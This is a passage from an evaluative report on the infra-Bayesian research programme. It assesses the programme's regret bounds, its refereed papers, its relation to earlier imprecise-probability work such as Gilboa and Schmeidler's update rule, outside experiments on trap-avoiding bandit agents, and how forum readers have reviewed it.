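| *D*<sub>Z</sub> | Number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses | Yes, at least in proportion |
| *D*<sub>W</sub> | Number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome | Unknown |
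| *S* | How far the credal sets stay from just grazing the edge of the possible outcomes (at most 1) | Yes |
| *R* | How unevenly the problem is scaled | Yes |
| *C* | Difference between the highest and lowest possible reward | No lower bound given |

*S* is the least familiar of these. Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, a hypothesis places the average outcome somewhere on a certain straight line across the disc, and the reward is the position along that line, measured from its midpoint. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, only a short piece of it lies inside the disc, and the worst-case reward is −0.141. A learner that misplaces the line by 0.01, so that it only touches the disc, would put the worst case at 0, an error 14 times as large as its error about the line. For a line through the centre, the same mistake changes the worst case by only 0.00005. For the line near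 the edge, *S* is at least 0.141, which multiplies the regret bound by up to 7.

The theorem also excludes some very simple problems, because a hypothesis may constrain the average outcome with equations but not with inequalities. It does not cover a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, since an equation on a single number can only pick out one value or allow every value. Kosoy shows that lifting this restriction would be difficult. In one family of problems that approaches hypotheses based on inequalities, regret must grow at least as fast as *N* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1), where *D* is the dimension of the space of arms. The power is 0.8 when *D* = 11 and 0.98 when *D* = 101, which is close to the rate for an agent that learns nothing.

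Kosoy was candid that the bound was probably not the best possible. Ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of *D* features, are a special case of her problem. For them her theorem gives regret of order *D*²√*N*, but earlier researchers had already achieved *D*√*N*. With *D* = 10 and *N* = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | Her theorem, *D*²√*N* | Known to be possible, *D*√*N* |
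|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Regret per round | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Rounds needed to bring regret per round down to 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million |

The omitted constants are large even in the classical result. The thesis quotes that bound in full as *D*√(3072 *N* (ln *N*)³) + 2. For the same *D* and *N*, the bound is about 28 million, but regret can't exceed 2 million when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound becomes informative only after about 640 million rounds. Large constants aren't a particular fault of Kosoy's work, since learning theorists care mainly about how regret grows, and algorithms usually do much better than their proved bounds. But a funder shouldn't read a regret bound as a forecast of how a real system would perform.

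### A general theory of when learning is possible

In the 2025 paper, which Kosoy had announced on the forum as *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Appel and Kosoy closed the gap between *D*² and *D* as part of building a version of the decision-estimation coefficient for hypotheses that are credal sets. Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed the original coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn to act well in a given class of problems. For ordinary hypotheses, it gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret.

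The original coefficient comes from an imaginary contest. The learner has a current estimate of how the world responds to each action, and it chooses how often to take each one. An opponent then picks a hypothesis that the learner's observations would barely distinguish from the estimate. The average squared Hellinger distance between the hypothesis and the estimate must be at most ε², where ε is a chosen tolerance. Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The coefficient is the learner's expected loss per round under the opponent's hypothesis, if the learner has chosen its frequencies as well as it can.

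For example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. According to the estimate, a risky action gives a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, but under a rival hypothesis it gives that reward 90% of the time. A learner that always plays safe would never see any evidence for the rival, and would lose 0.3 per round if the rival were true. If it takes the risky action slightly more than 9.5% of the time, the rival's average squared distance from the estimate rises above 0.01, so with ε = 0.1 the opponent can no longer choose the rival. If the estimate is right, the learner loses an average of 0.1 each time it takes the risky action, or about 0.0095 per round. This is the coefficient if these are the only two hypotheses. A small coefficient means that the learner can find out what it needs to know while giving up little reward.

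Appel and Kosoy had to change three things to make this work with credal sets:

- **Distance.** A hypothesis is now close to the estimate if its set contains something close to the estimate. If the estimate gives a coin a 0.55 chance of heads, the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.7" is at distance zero. If the estimate is 0.8, the distance is measured to 0.7, the nearest value the hypothesis allows.
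- **Loss.** The learner compares the hypothesis's best worst-case reward with the reward that its own estimate predicts, since the real environment may be kinder than the worst case.
- **Cutoff.** Foster and colleagues' best algorithm did not carry over well, because nobody could show a guarantee for hypotheses too far from the estimate. Appel and Kosoy replaced the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, which they call "fuzzy". A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but at half weight.

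In the paper, the learner forms its estimate using an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market. That is impossible, so the market's total error is limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared distances add up to at most about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds the learner plays.

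Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overstates the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis implies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the market forecasts 0.9, the forecast fits the hypothesis, but the learner will still overvalue the arm. The classical theory doesn't have this problem, because there an accurate forecast of outcomes is also an accurate forecast of rewards.

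Appel and Kosoy's upper bound on regret over *T* rounds is roughly 2*T* times the coefficient, plus a term for estimation errors. Their lower bound is weaker than the one Foster and colleagues proved, so a gap remains between the regret Appel and Kosoy's algorithm achieves and the regret they can prove is unavoidable. The paper compares the two bounds for coefficients that shrink at different speeds as ε gets smaller. The last column applies the paper's formulas to a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and estimation errors.

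| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*<sup>1/2</sup> | Does not apply | At most 1,000 |
| ε<sup>1/2</sup> | *T*<sup>3/4</sup> | *T*<sup>1/2</sup> | Between 1,000 and 32,000 |
| ε<sup>1/3</sup> | *T*<sup>5/6</sup> | *T*<sup>3/4</sup> | Between 32,000 and 100,000 |

The bounds are still tight enough to settle the cruder question of whether any learner can keep its regret below *T* raised to some fixed exponent less than 1. A learner can do this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can.

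Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two known problems. For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypotheses, as in the classical theory, rather than to its square. In the example with *D* = 10, the bound falls from 100,000 to 10,000.

The second problem adds a state that changes as the learner acts, like the position of a piece in a board game, and the adversary partly controls how it changes. Yi Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner can keep its regret from growing faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *T* is the number of games. Appel and Kosoy reduced this to *T*<sup>1/2</sup>, but their bound depends more heavily on the number of states. With rewards scaled the same way in both papers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when *T* exceeds the number of actions times the seventh power of the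 number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that takes 40 million games, so the improvement is mostly of theoretical interest.

This second problem also gives the best argument for comparing the learner with a worst-case value, although that benchmark can seem too easy. Tian and colleagues showed that if the learner is compared with the best action in hindsight, its regret can grow exponentially with the length of a game. A theorist who wants a guarantee that holds in general therefore has to use a weaker benchmark.

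Like the thesis, the 2025 paper did not show that its algorithm could run in a reasonable time. In the special case that Kosoy and Pathak later made tractable, their simplest learner plays arms in blocks of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes of each block to reduce noise. Its regret over *T* rounds is about *n* + *T*/√*n*. Over a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 give a regret of about 20,000. The √*T* rate of their main algorithm would give about 1,000 on the same rough scale.

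### Predictions with more than one answer

*Ambiguous Online Learning* uses no probabilities. In each round, the learner sees a question and names a set of possible answers. An adversary then reveals one of the answers that the true hypothesis allows. The learner is right if its set contains the revealed answer and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy gives the example of a program that learns the grammar of a programming language by reading files. After "2=", the only legal next symbol in Python is another "=", but after "2==" there are many. A learner that always answers "any symbol" would always include the next symbol, but it would be wrong whenever the grammar forbids something.

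The main theorem sorts all such problems into three groups by how many mistakes the best learner can be forced to make over *N* rounds. The group depends on two measures of the hypotheses' complexity: the Littlestone dimension, which is standard in the field, and a new one that Kosoy calls the ambiguous Littlestone dimension. Ignoring logarithms, the number of mistakes stops growing if both are finite, grows like √*N* if only the new one is infinite, and grows in proportion to *N* if both are infinite. Over a million rounds, that means about 1,000 mistakes in the second case and up to a million in the third.

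An example from the paper shows where the √*N* comes from. There are 1,000 questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1, and 1,000 hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, one particular question always has the answer 1 and the others can have either. The adversary asks the same question up to 1,000 times before moving on to the next. If the learner keeps answering "0 or 1", the adversary always reveals 1, and the true hypothesis may be the one that rules out 0 for that question, which makes all 1,000 answers mistakes. If the learner ever answers "1" alone, the adversary reveals 0, which makes that answer a mistake and eliminates only one hypothesis. Over a million rounds the adversary can force 999 mistakes, almost exactly the square root of the number of rounds. With ordinary hypotheses that give one answer to each question, a learner can always choose the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses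 support, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them and the learner makes fewer than 10 mistakes.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* is further from infra-Bayesianism than the bandit papers are. It assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, though this assumption is easier to satisfy than usual because a hypothesis can leave a lot unspecified. In the forum post of the same name announcing the paper, Kosoy described it as a "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory", the part of the agenda about how complicated patterns are built from simpler ones. Its acceptance is therefore better evidence that Kosoy can produce results learning theorists value than it is evidence about the theory of 2020.

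### What acceptance certifies

Learning-theory conferences generally ask referees whether a paper's theorems are correct, new and important to the field, and whether the writing is clear. Referees are well placed to judge novelty, because someone who works on regret bounds will know Foster and colleagues' theory and can see within a few hours what Appel and Kosoy added to it. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the 2025 paper did more than restate known results in new terms. It is hard for an outsider to establish the same about the forum posts.

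Correctness is harder to judge. Appel and Kosoy's paper takes up 83 pages of the proceedings, of which about 13 are main text and nearly all the rest are proofs. Referees usually have several papers to review in a few weeks, so they tend to read the main text carefully and check only proofs that seem doubtful or especially important. Few would go through 70 pages line by line. Kosoy's 2026 paper has 38 pages, so its referees could more easily have checked most of it.

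Careful readers also miss errors in shorter papers. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, only one of three readers found the gaps in the main proof of the paper on delayed feedback. If each referee had a one in three chance of noticing a gap, three independent referees would all miss it about 30% of the time. One example can't establish the real rate, but it is a good reason not to treat acceptance as a guarantee that every proof is right.

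Unlike the work on physicalism, the bandit results also have support from different methods that lead to similar answers. Kosoy's thesis obtained a √*N* regret rate by discarding hypotheses, while Appel and Kosoy obtained the same rate with a prediction market and the decision-estimation coefficient. Kosoy and Pathak obtained it again for a special case. An error in one proof would probably not invalidate the √*N* rate, though it might change how regret depends on the other parameters. The same few people wrote all three works and could have repeated a mistaken assumption, but the agreement is still more reassuring than a single long proof.

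Acceptance gives almost no information about whether the work will make AI safer. Appel and Kosoy motivated their paper with household robots, self-driving cars and an AI system that manages investments, and their introduction does not mention AI alignment. Kosoy's 2026 examples were a moving car, suggested emojis and data compression. A referee could have recommended both papers while believing the alignment agenda was hopeless. Kosoy and Pathak's preprint opens with artificial superintelligence and presents unrealizable learning as a step towards controlling it. But a referee would still mainly be judging an algorithm and some proofs that related problems are intractable.

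A proceedings page shows that a paper was accepted, but not what doubts the referees had, how close the decision was, or whether another conference had already rejected the paper. Two acceptances in consecutive years make luck a less likely explanation, particularly because the papers address different problems.

### Why the foundations appeared on forums

We can largely only infer why Kosoy and Appel published the foundations on forums first, but Kosoy's description of her working method to Filan suggests one reason. She begins with an informal problem about AI, looks for the simplest mathematical model in which she can prove something non-trivial, and then removes the simplifying assumptions one at a time. If the mathematics produces results that make no sense for the original problem, she changes the model. She expects the separate lines of work to merge eventually into one theory of AI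 and alignment.

Forum posts suit this kind of research because they can mix philosophy with mathematics, run to any length, and present definitions before anyone knows which theorems will follow. The readers who care most about the original problem are also on the forums. A conference paper needs a finished result that matters to people outside the programme, and preparing one takes a lot of work. Kosoy's thesis, for example, runs to more than 165 pages, mostly to prove bounds for one family of bandit problems. Two researchers who think advanced AI may arrive soon could reasonably prefer to spend that time on the theory itself.

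The case against is that the authors went without expert criticism when it would have been most useful. A referee who knew imprecise probability might have pointed out Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule in 2020 and asked for standard terms and a clear account of what was new. Instead the authors built a large theory in their own notation, part of which is now obsolete. Learning theorists had little reason to look at it before the thesis appeared in 2024. By then, the founding posts were almost four years old, and funders had been making grants on the basis of the programme for just as long.

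The authors have partly answered this criticism by writing papers that assume no knowledge of the posts. But they chose the results that were easiest to separate from the rest, and those depend least on the theory's most distinctive ideas. The update rule would be a good candidate for the next submission. A short paper could define the rule, prove that it keeps an agent's plans consistent and compare it with Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If it allowed only finitely many outcomes, as adamShimi's explainer did, referees could realistically check every line.

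## How imprecise-probability and learning-theory researchers have responded

Very few specialists outside Kosoy and Appel's circle have responded to infra-Bayesianism in print. A search in December 2026 found one outside paper that uses the theory and no published criticism of it by a specialist in imprecise probability or learning theory. How much this matters depends partly on how much of the theory already existed in those fields.

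### What specialists would recognise

Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probability relies heavily on lower previsions. The lower prevision of a payoff is its lowest expected value over the credal set. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a lower prevision of 0.4. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives the standard result that the lower previsions of all payoffs determine the credal set exactly. Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution as a rule that assigns values to payoffs, so a specialist would soon recognise the description.

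Economists had also gone beyond plain credal sets. In the "variational preferences" that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini described in 2006, a constant is added to each distribution's expected utility. Less plausible distributions get larger constants, so they are rarely the worst case. The constant *b* in an infradistribution is added in the same way.

The best-known justification of maximin comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In 1989 they proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. One condition is that the person never dislikes hedging between two equally good options.

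Not all specialists in imprecise probability accept maximin. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several decision rules, using the example of a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. A bet on tails is worth at least 0.30 and a bet on heads at least 0.28, so maximin prefers tails if the agent cannot randomise. Under another rule, which Walley favoured, an agent rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set, so it could choose either bet. Infra-Bayesian researchers usually defend maximin on the grounds that it allows guarantees such as regret bounds.

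Control theorists had applied maximin to planning by 2005, when Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published work on robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states, with known probabilities of moving between them after each action. The robust version replaces those probabilities with sets of possible probabilities, and the agent plans for the worst case within them. In the basic robust version, the agent knows these sets in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which hypothesis is right.

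Kosoy and Pathak describe agnostic learning as learning theorists' standard response to non-realizability. It assumes nothing about the environment and requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Such guarantees are usually unattainable in reinforcement learning because the learner would need far too much data. Kosoy's bandit framework still assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but it lets each hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified.

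Learning theorists had also studied similar adversaries. In one line of work, the adversary may pick any "smooth" distribution, meaning one that does not concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes. The smooth distributions form a credal set, so Kosoy and Pathak count this as a special case of their adversary, although in that work the learner already knows the set. They found a closer match in a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, where each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable answers to a question and the learner has to guess one of them. Kosoy also relates learning with ambiguous answers to "apple tasting", an older problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it.

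| Part of the theory | Earlier work | What Kosoy and Appel add |
|---|---|---|
| Credal sets | Levi; Walley | Nothing claimed |
| Maximin | Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) | Nothing claimed |
| Valuing payoffs by their worst case | Lower previsions; variational preferences | A general object with both scale factors and constants |
| Consistent updating | Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) | An equivalent rule in a form that a program can apply |
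| Planning against a set of environments | Robust Markov decision processes | General regret bounds for learning which set is right |
| Newcomb-like problems | A long debate in philosophy | A treatment within a theory of learning |
| Physicalism | None that the authors name | The whole construction |

The authors' strongest claim to novelty is therefore in the lower half of the table. One of them doubted in a forum comment that the theory's guarantees needed the update rule, and thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice.

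### An urn that reverses a plan

The update rule is still the clearest point of comparison between the theory and earlier work, because a small example shows the problem it solves. In an example the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet pays 1. The credal set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and black has anything from 0 to 2/3.

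Before the draw, the agent chooses between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". It then learns that the ball is not yellow, and may reconsider. The table shows only the two extreme urns, because every other mix of black and yellow balls gives a value at least as high as the lower of those two.

| Bet | If the other 60 are yellow | If the other 60 are black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
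| Before the draw: red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Before the draw: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | **2/3** |
| After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately: red | 1 | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately: black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| After "not yellow", keeping the yellow payoff: red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", keeping the yellow payoff: black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | **2/3** |

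The agent starts with the bet on "black or yellow". Both bets would have paid on yellow, so the news only rules out a case in which the choice made no difference. But if the agent updates each distribution separately, it now prefers red and would even pay a small fee to swap its bet, although it had judged the swapped plan to be worth half as much.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by carrying forward what the agent would have won in the excluded case. In the notation of infradistributions, each member's scale factor λ becomes the probability that the ball is not yellow, and its constant *b* becomes the expected payoff from yellow. If the other 60 balls are yellow, λ is 1/3 and *b* is 2/3. If they are black, λ is 1 and *b* is 0. A bet on black is then worth 2/3 in both urns (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 in the first, 1 × 2/3 + 0 in the second). The rule also rescales the results so that a sure payoff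 of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1, but no rescaling is needed here.

A rule in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper on updating ambiguous beliefs gives the same answer. After an event, the agent assigns both options the same payoff in the excluded case and compares them using its original preferences. If yellow is excluded and has a payoff of 1, the choice between red and black becomes the original choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and the agent stays with black.

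They paid particular attention to a pessimistic version, in which the agent imagines that the excluded case would have brought the best possible payoff. For some credal sets, including this one, this means keeping only the distributions that made the observation most likely. "Not yellow" is most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, which leaves 30 red and 60 black, so black is the better bet, with probability 2/3 against 1/3 for red.

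The main advantage of Kosoy and Appel's version is convenience, because it gives an explicit set of members to update. Aryal and colleagues point out that the basic update, before rescaling, creates no new corner points. A program can therefore store the corners of a finite set and update only those.

Under both rules, two agents with the same beliefs and evidence can bet on different colours because of a payoff that neither can still receive, which some theorists consider a serious drawback. For example, if yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have valued red at 1/3 and black at 0 from the start, and would choose red after the same news.

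Researchers who study robust Markov decision processes usually avoid reversals by instead assuming rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the probabilities at each step separately. In the urn, the chance of yellow and the share of red among the remaining balls could then vary independently. The adversary could suppose that there are no yellow balls and that every ball is red, which makes "black or yellow" worth 0. The worst case for "red or yellow" is still 1/3, so the agent prefers red both before and after the news. Its plan is consistent, but only because the enlarged set of probabilities allows the number of red balls to differ from 30. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps that number at 30, which is an advantage over rectangularity, but the 1993 rule does so too.

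Specialists have not agreed on one rule for updating imprecise models. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) states that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update, because different rules suit different classes of credal sets.

### Citations, talks and one direct exchange

A search of the preprint server arXiv for "infra-Bayesianism" on 6 December 2026 returned one paper, by Aryal and colleagues. Searches for papers citing the authors' refereed work found only the authors' own papers.

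| Type of response | Number found | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Use by outsiders | 1 paper | Aryal and colleagues, who cite the forum posts and none of the refereed papers |
| Passing mention by outsiders | No papers; 1 wiki page | A short entry on nLab |
| Criticism by outsiders | 0 papers | None |
| Citation by the authors themselves | 1 paper | Kosoy and Pathak |

Such searches miss some citations, particularly in books and in papers not on preprint servers, but they are enough to rule out wide uptake of the theory under its own name. The entry on nLab, a wiki for research mathematicians, places infra-Bayesianism under imprecise probability, describes it in a few sentences and has not changed since May 2023.

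Specialists have responded favourably as referees, accepting a journal article as well as the two conference papers. Kosoy submitted an article version of her bandit thesis to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025. The journal published the 75-page article that July. Journals generally give referees more time than conferences do and can ask for changes before deciding, so this acceptance is somewhat better evidence that the proofs are correct than a conference acceptance would be, though it covers only the bandit results.

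The article was also easier for specialists to find and understand than the forum posts. Kosoy wrote its abstract in terms they already used, such as "credal set", "lower prevision" and "zero-sum game", where the 2020 posts had introduced new ones.

The first version of *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) mentions neither infra-Bayesianism nor Kosoy and Appel, though its subject makes it the most natural place to look for a reaction in 2026. The paper develops a way to compute with credal sets by successive approximation, and Aryal and colleagues cite it as related work.

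Edalat and colleagues update each distribution separately and report the range of results. In one of their examples, between 1% and 5% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 85% to 95% of those who have it and gives a false positive in 1% to 10% of those who do not. After a positive result, the chance of disease is between 7.9% and 83.3%, while using the midpoint of each range gives 33.6%.

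The example has no payoffs, so no plan can be reversed. Edalat and colleagues name sequential decisions as future work, where they would have to deal with the problem that the urn illustrates. It is easy to explain why they don't mention infra-Bayesianism without assuming that they considered and rejected it.

SIPTA, the society for imprecise probability, has run an online seminar roughly once a month since May 2022. None of its 37 talks up to June 2026 was about infra-Bayesianism, although several covered closely related topics. In November 2024 Jason Konek discussed Savage's assumption that the probabilities of states do not depend on what the agent does, which fails in Newcomb's problem. In May 2026 Marnix Suilen spoke about robust decision processes in which the agent cannot see the true state. Appel and Kosoy cite a survey that Suilen co-wrote, so they at least follow this literature.

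The most direct comment from a researcher with a similar theory came in a forum discussion. The researcher had written a paper on pessimistic agents, which also plan for the worst, and saw a resemblance to infra-Bayesianism. A respondent who had read part of the paper thought the two were very different, because the paper used pessimism to avoid traps and assumed realizability, while infra-Bayesianism dealt with non-realizability and barely addressed traps.

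The researcher accepted that description of the theorems but maintained that the two kinds of agent choose actions in a similar way, and described the two theories as "taking similar objects and proving very different sorts of things". The respondent agreed that both use maximin and that someone might be able to merge them. Both points hold, because two agents can follow nearly the same rule while the theorems about them rest on different assumptions. The exchange ended there, without addressing whether either theory's proofs were correct.

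### The experiments of May 2026

The paper by Aryal and colleagues is the only known attempt by outsiders to build and test an infra-Bayesian agent. The project came from SPAR, a programme that pairs people who want to work on AI safety with mentors, so the range of its fifteen authors' affiliations, which include MIT, Purdue and the University of Zurich, is weak evidence of wide academic interest. SPAR and the organisation Kairos provided all the funding. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago was the mentor, and the other fourteen authors contributed equally. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author, so the team was independent of them, but not of the AI safety community. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper, though workshops usually review less strictly than the main conference.

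The team first checked its program by testing whether an infra-Bayesian agent with only one member in its set behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should. The two agents had identical results in four two-armed bandit problems.

In the next test, each arm had a range of possible success rates, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The rates could change in any way every round, so past results couldn't be used to predict future rates. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, when the rates are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm. An agent that always chooses arm 1 can lose 0.5 per round, when the rates are 0.3 and 0.8.

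This comparison depends on which Bayesian agent the team chose. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme pair of rates, and only one of those pairs, 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2. The test therefore shows that maximin gives a definite answer without a prior, but not that a sensible Bayesian agent would do worse.

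In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box always holds $1, and the other holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Taking only the second box earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it earns an average of $9, while taking both earns $2. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy they tested.

However, the team had given the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and only had to calculate each policy's average reward. An ordinary agent with the same model of how predictions depend on policies would presumably do just as well.

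The trap experiment is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe, with only these rewards, or risky, in which case the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which but not to whether the world is risky, and it plans for the worse case.

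Its competitors were two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent always takes the arm with the highest expected reward, while a Thompson-sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
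| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent.

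The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. That arm then yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average and the other yields 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds therefore corresponds to one such pull. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose it 99 times out of 100. In both settings, the agent typically found the arm that yields a reward less often and stayed with it.

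On the same assumption, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which would avoid the trap if it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. At 4%, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3, the same as the other arm. The Bayesian agents that failed had a prior of 1%, so a moderately cautious prior would probably have prevented most of the damage. The infra-Bayesian agent's real advantage is that it needs no such prior, but it gets less reward whenever the world turns out to be safe.

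The main weakness of the experiments is the choice of comparison agents. They included neither an agent from robust reinforcement learning nor a simple maximin agent that updates each distribution separately. In the test with ranges of success rates, any maximin agent would have chosen arm 2. The results therefore do not show whether what distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from older robust methods, such as its update rule, made any difference. A version of the urn with repeated draws would be a better test, because the infra-Bayesian rule and separate updating lead to different bets there.

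Aryal and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They show that a computer can run a small infra-Bayesian agent and that the agent behaves as the theory predicts. Their program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing state, and the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### What the silence could mean

Specialists may have said nothing about infra-Bayesianism because they have not read it, think it is not new, or see no use for it in their own work. Each explanation fits some parts of the theory better than others.

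Specialists have probably not responded to the 2020 forum posts because few have read them. The posts appeared where academics seldom look, and they used their own terms, so a specialist in credal sets who searched for the field's usual terms could easily miss them. One forum reader realised that the posts were original research only after searching for videos on "inframeasure theory" and finding none.

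The refereed papers do not have this problem, but they are recent. At the time of the search, the journal article and the first conference paper had been out for about 17 months, and the second conference paper for only a few months. A researcher who read one of them in late 2025 and started a project could still be writing it up. A lack of outside citations would mean more if it lasted until 2028 or so.

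Some specialists may have looked at the theory, recognised credal sets, maximin and the 1993 update rule, and stopped reading. Researchers rarely publish a paper to say that someone else's work is not new, so there would be little published record of this judgement. It is a plausible reaction to the theory's update rule, but less plausible for the bandit results, which referees accepted at both a journal and a conference.

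Lack of interest probably also plays a part. Many of SIPTA's talks concern statistics, engineering, finance or the logic of belief, and only a few deal with agents that act over many rounds. Computer scientists who use credal sets often have different aims too. For example, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, introduce a programming language in which the probability of a coin flip can be left unspecified, and they have no obvious need for a theory of regret. Such a specialist could think Kosoy and Appel's theorems are correct and original and still never cite them. The missing citations would not show whether the theorems help with AI safety, which these fields do not usually try to judge.

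Other researchers have reached similar ideas without using infra-Bayesianism. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David allow hypotheses that leave some answers open, and one of infra-Bayesianism's creators has observed that a theorem about games by Yi Tian and colleagues can be read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes. This is encouraging evidence that the theory's creators are asking questions other people find natural, but it also suggests that learning theorists can make progress on those questions without adopting the framework.

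Some researchers may have opinions they haven't published. Kosoy's ARIA project, for instance, ran alongside projects by specialists in logic and probability who could have discussed the theory with her. A talk at SIPTA's seminar would be an inexpensive way to get a public reaction, and the organisers say they especially welcome suggestions of prominent speakers from outside the field. If the talk covered the urn and the 1993 rule, the audience could say within an hour whether it considered the infra-Bayesian version an advance.

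## Whether forum review can check the proofs

Specialists have said little about infra-Bayesianism in print, so most of the public discussion has taken place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Readers there have questioned the theory's assumptions and helped clarify its definitions. But there is no public record of a reader finding an error in Kosoy and Appel's proofs, although Appel found a serious one more than a year after publishing the proof.

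### Votes, comments and yearly reviews

Anyone with an established account can vote a post up or down without giving a reason, and votes count for more when they come from users whose own contributions have scored well. Readers can also comment, and authors often reply. Once a year, LessWrong users review posts that are at least a year old. They nominate posts by voting, write reviews, and then vote on which posts have turned out to be most valuable. The reviewers are volunteers, and authors may review their own posts.

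LessWrong listed these figures for infra-Bayesian posts on 26 May 2026:

| Post | Points | Comments | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video series for beginners (2022) | 140 | 6 | 0 |
| *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) | 115 | 24 | 1 |
| Introduction to the theory (August 2020) | 111 | 62 | 2 |
| Matolcsi's general critique (2023) | 109 | 9 | 0 |
| Basic mathematics (August 2020) | 41 | 20 | 0 |
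| Decision theory (August 2020) | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Extension of the mathematics (December 2020) | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Matolcsi's technical companion (2023) | 9 | 4 | 0 |
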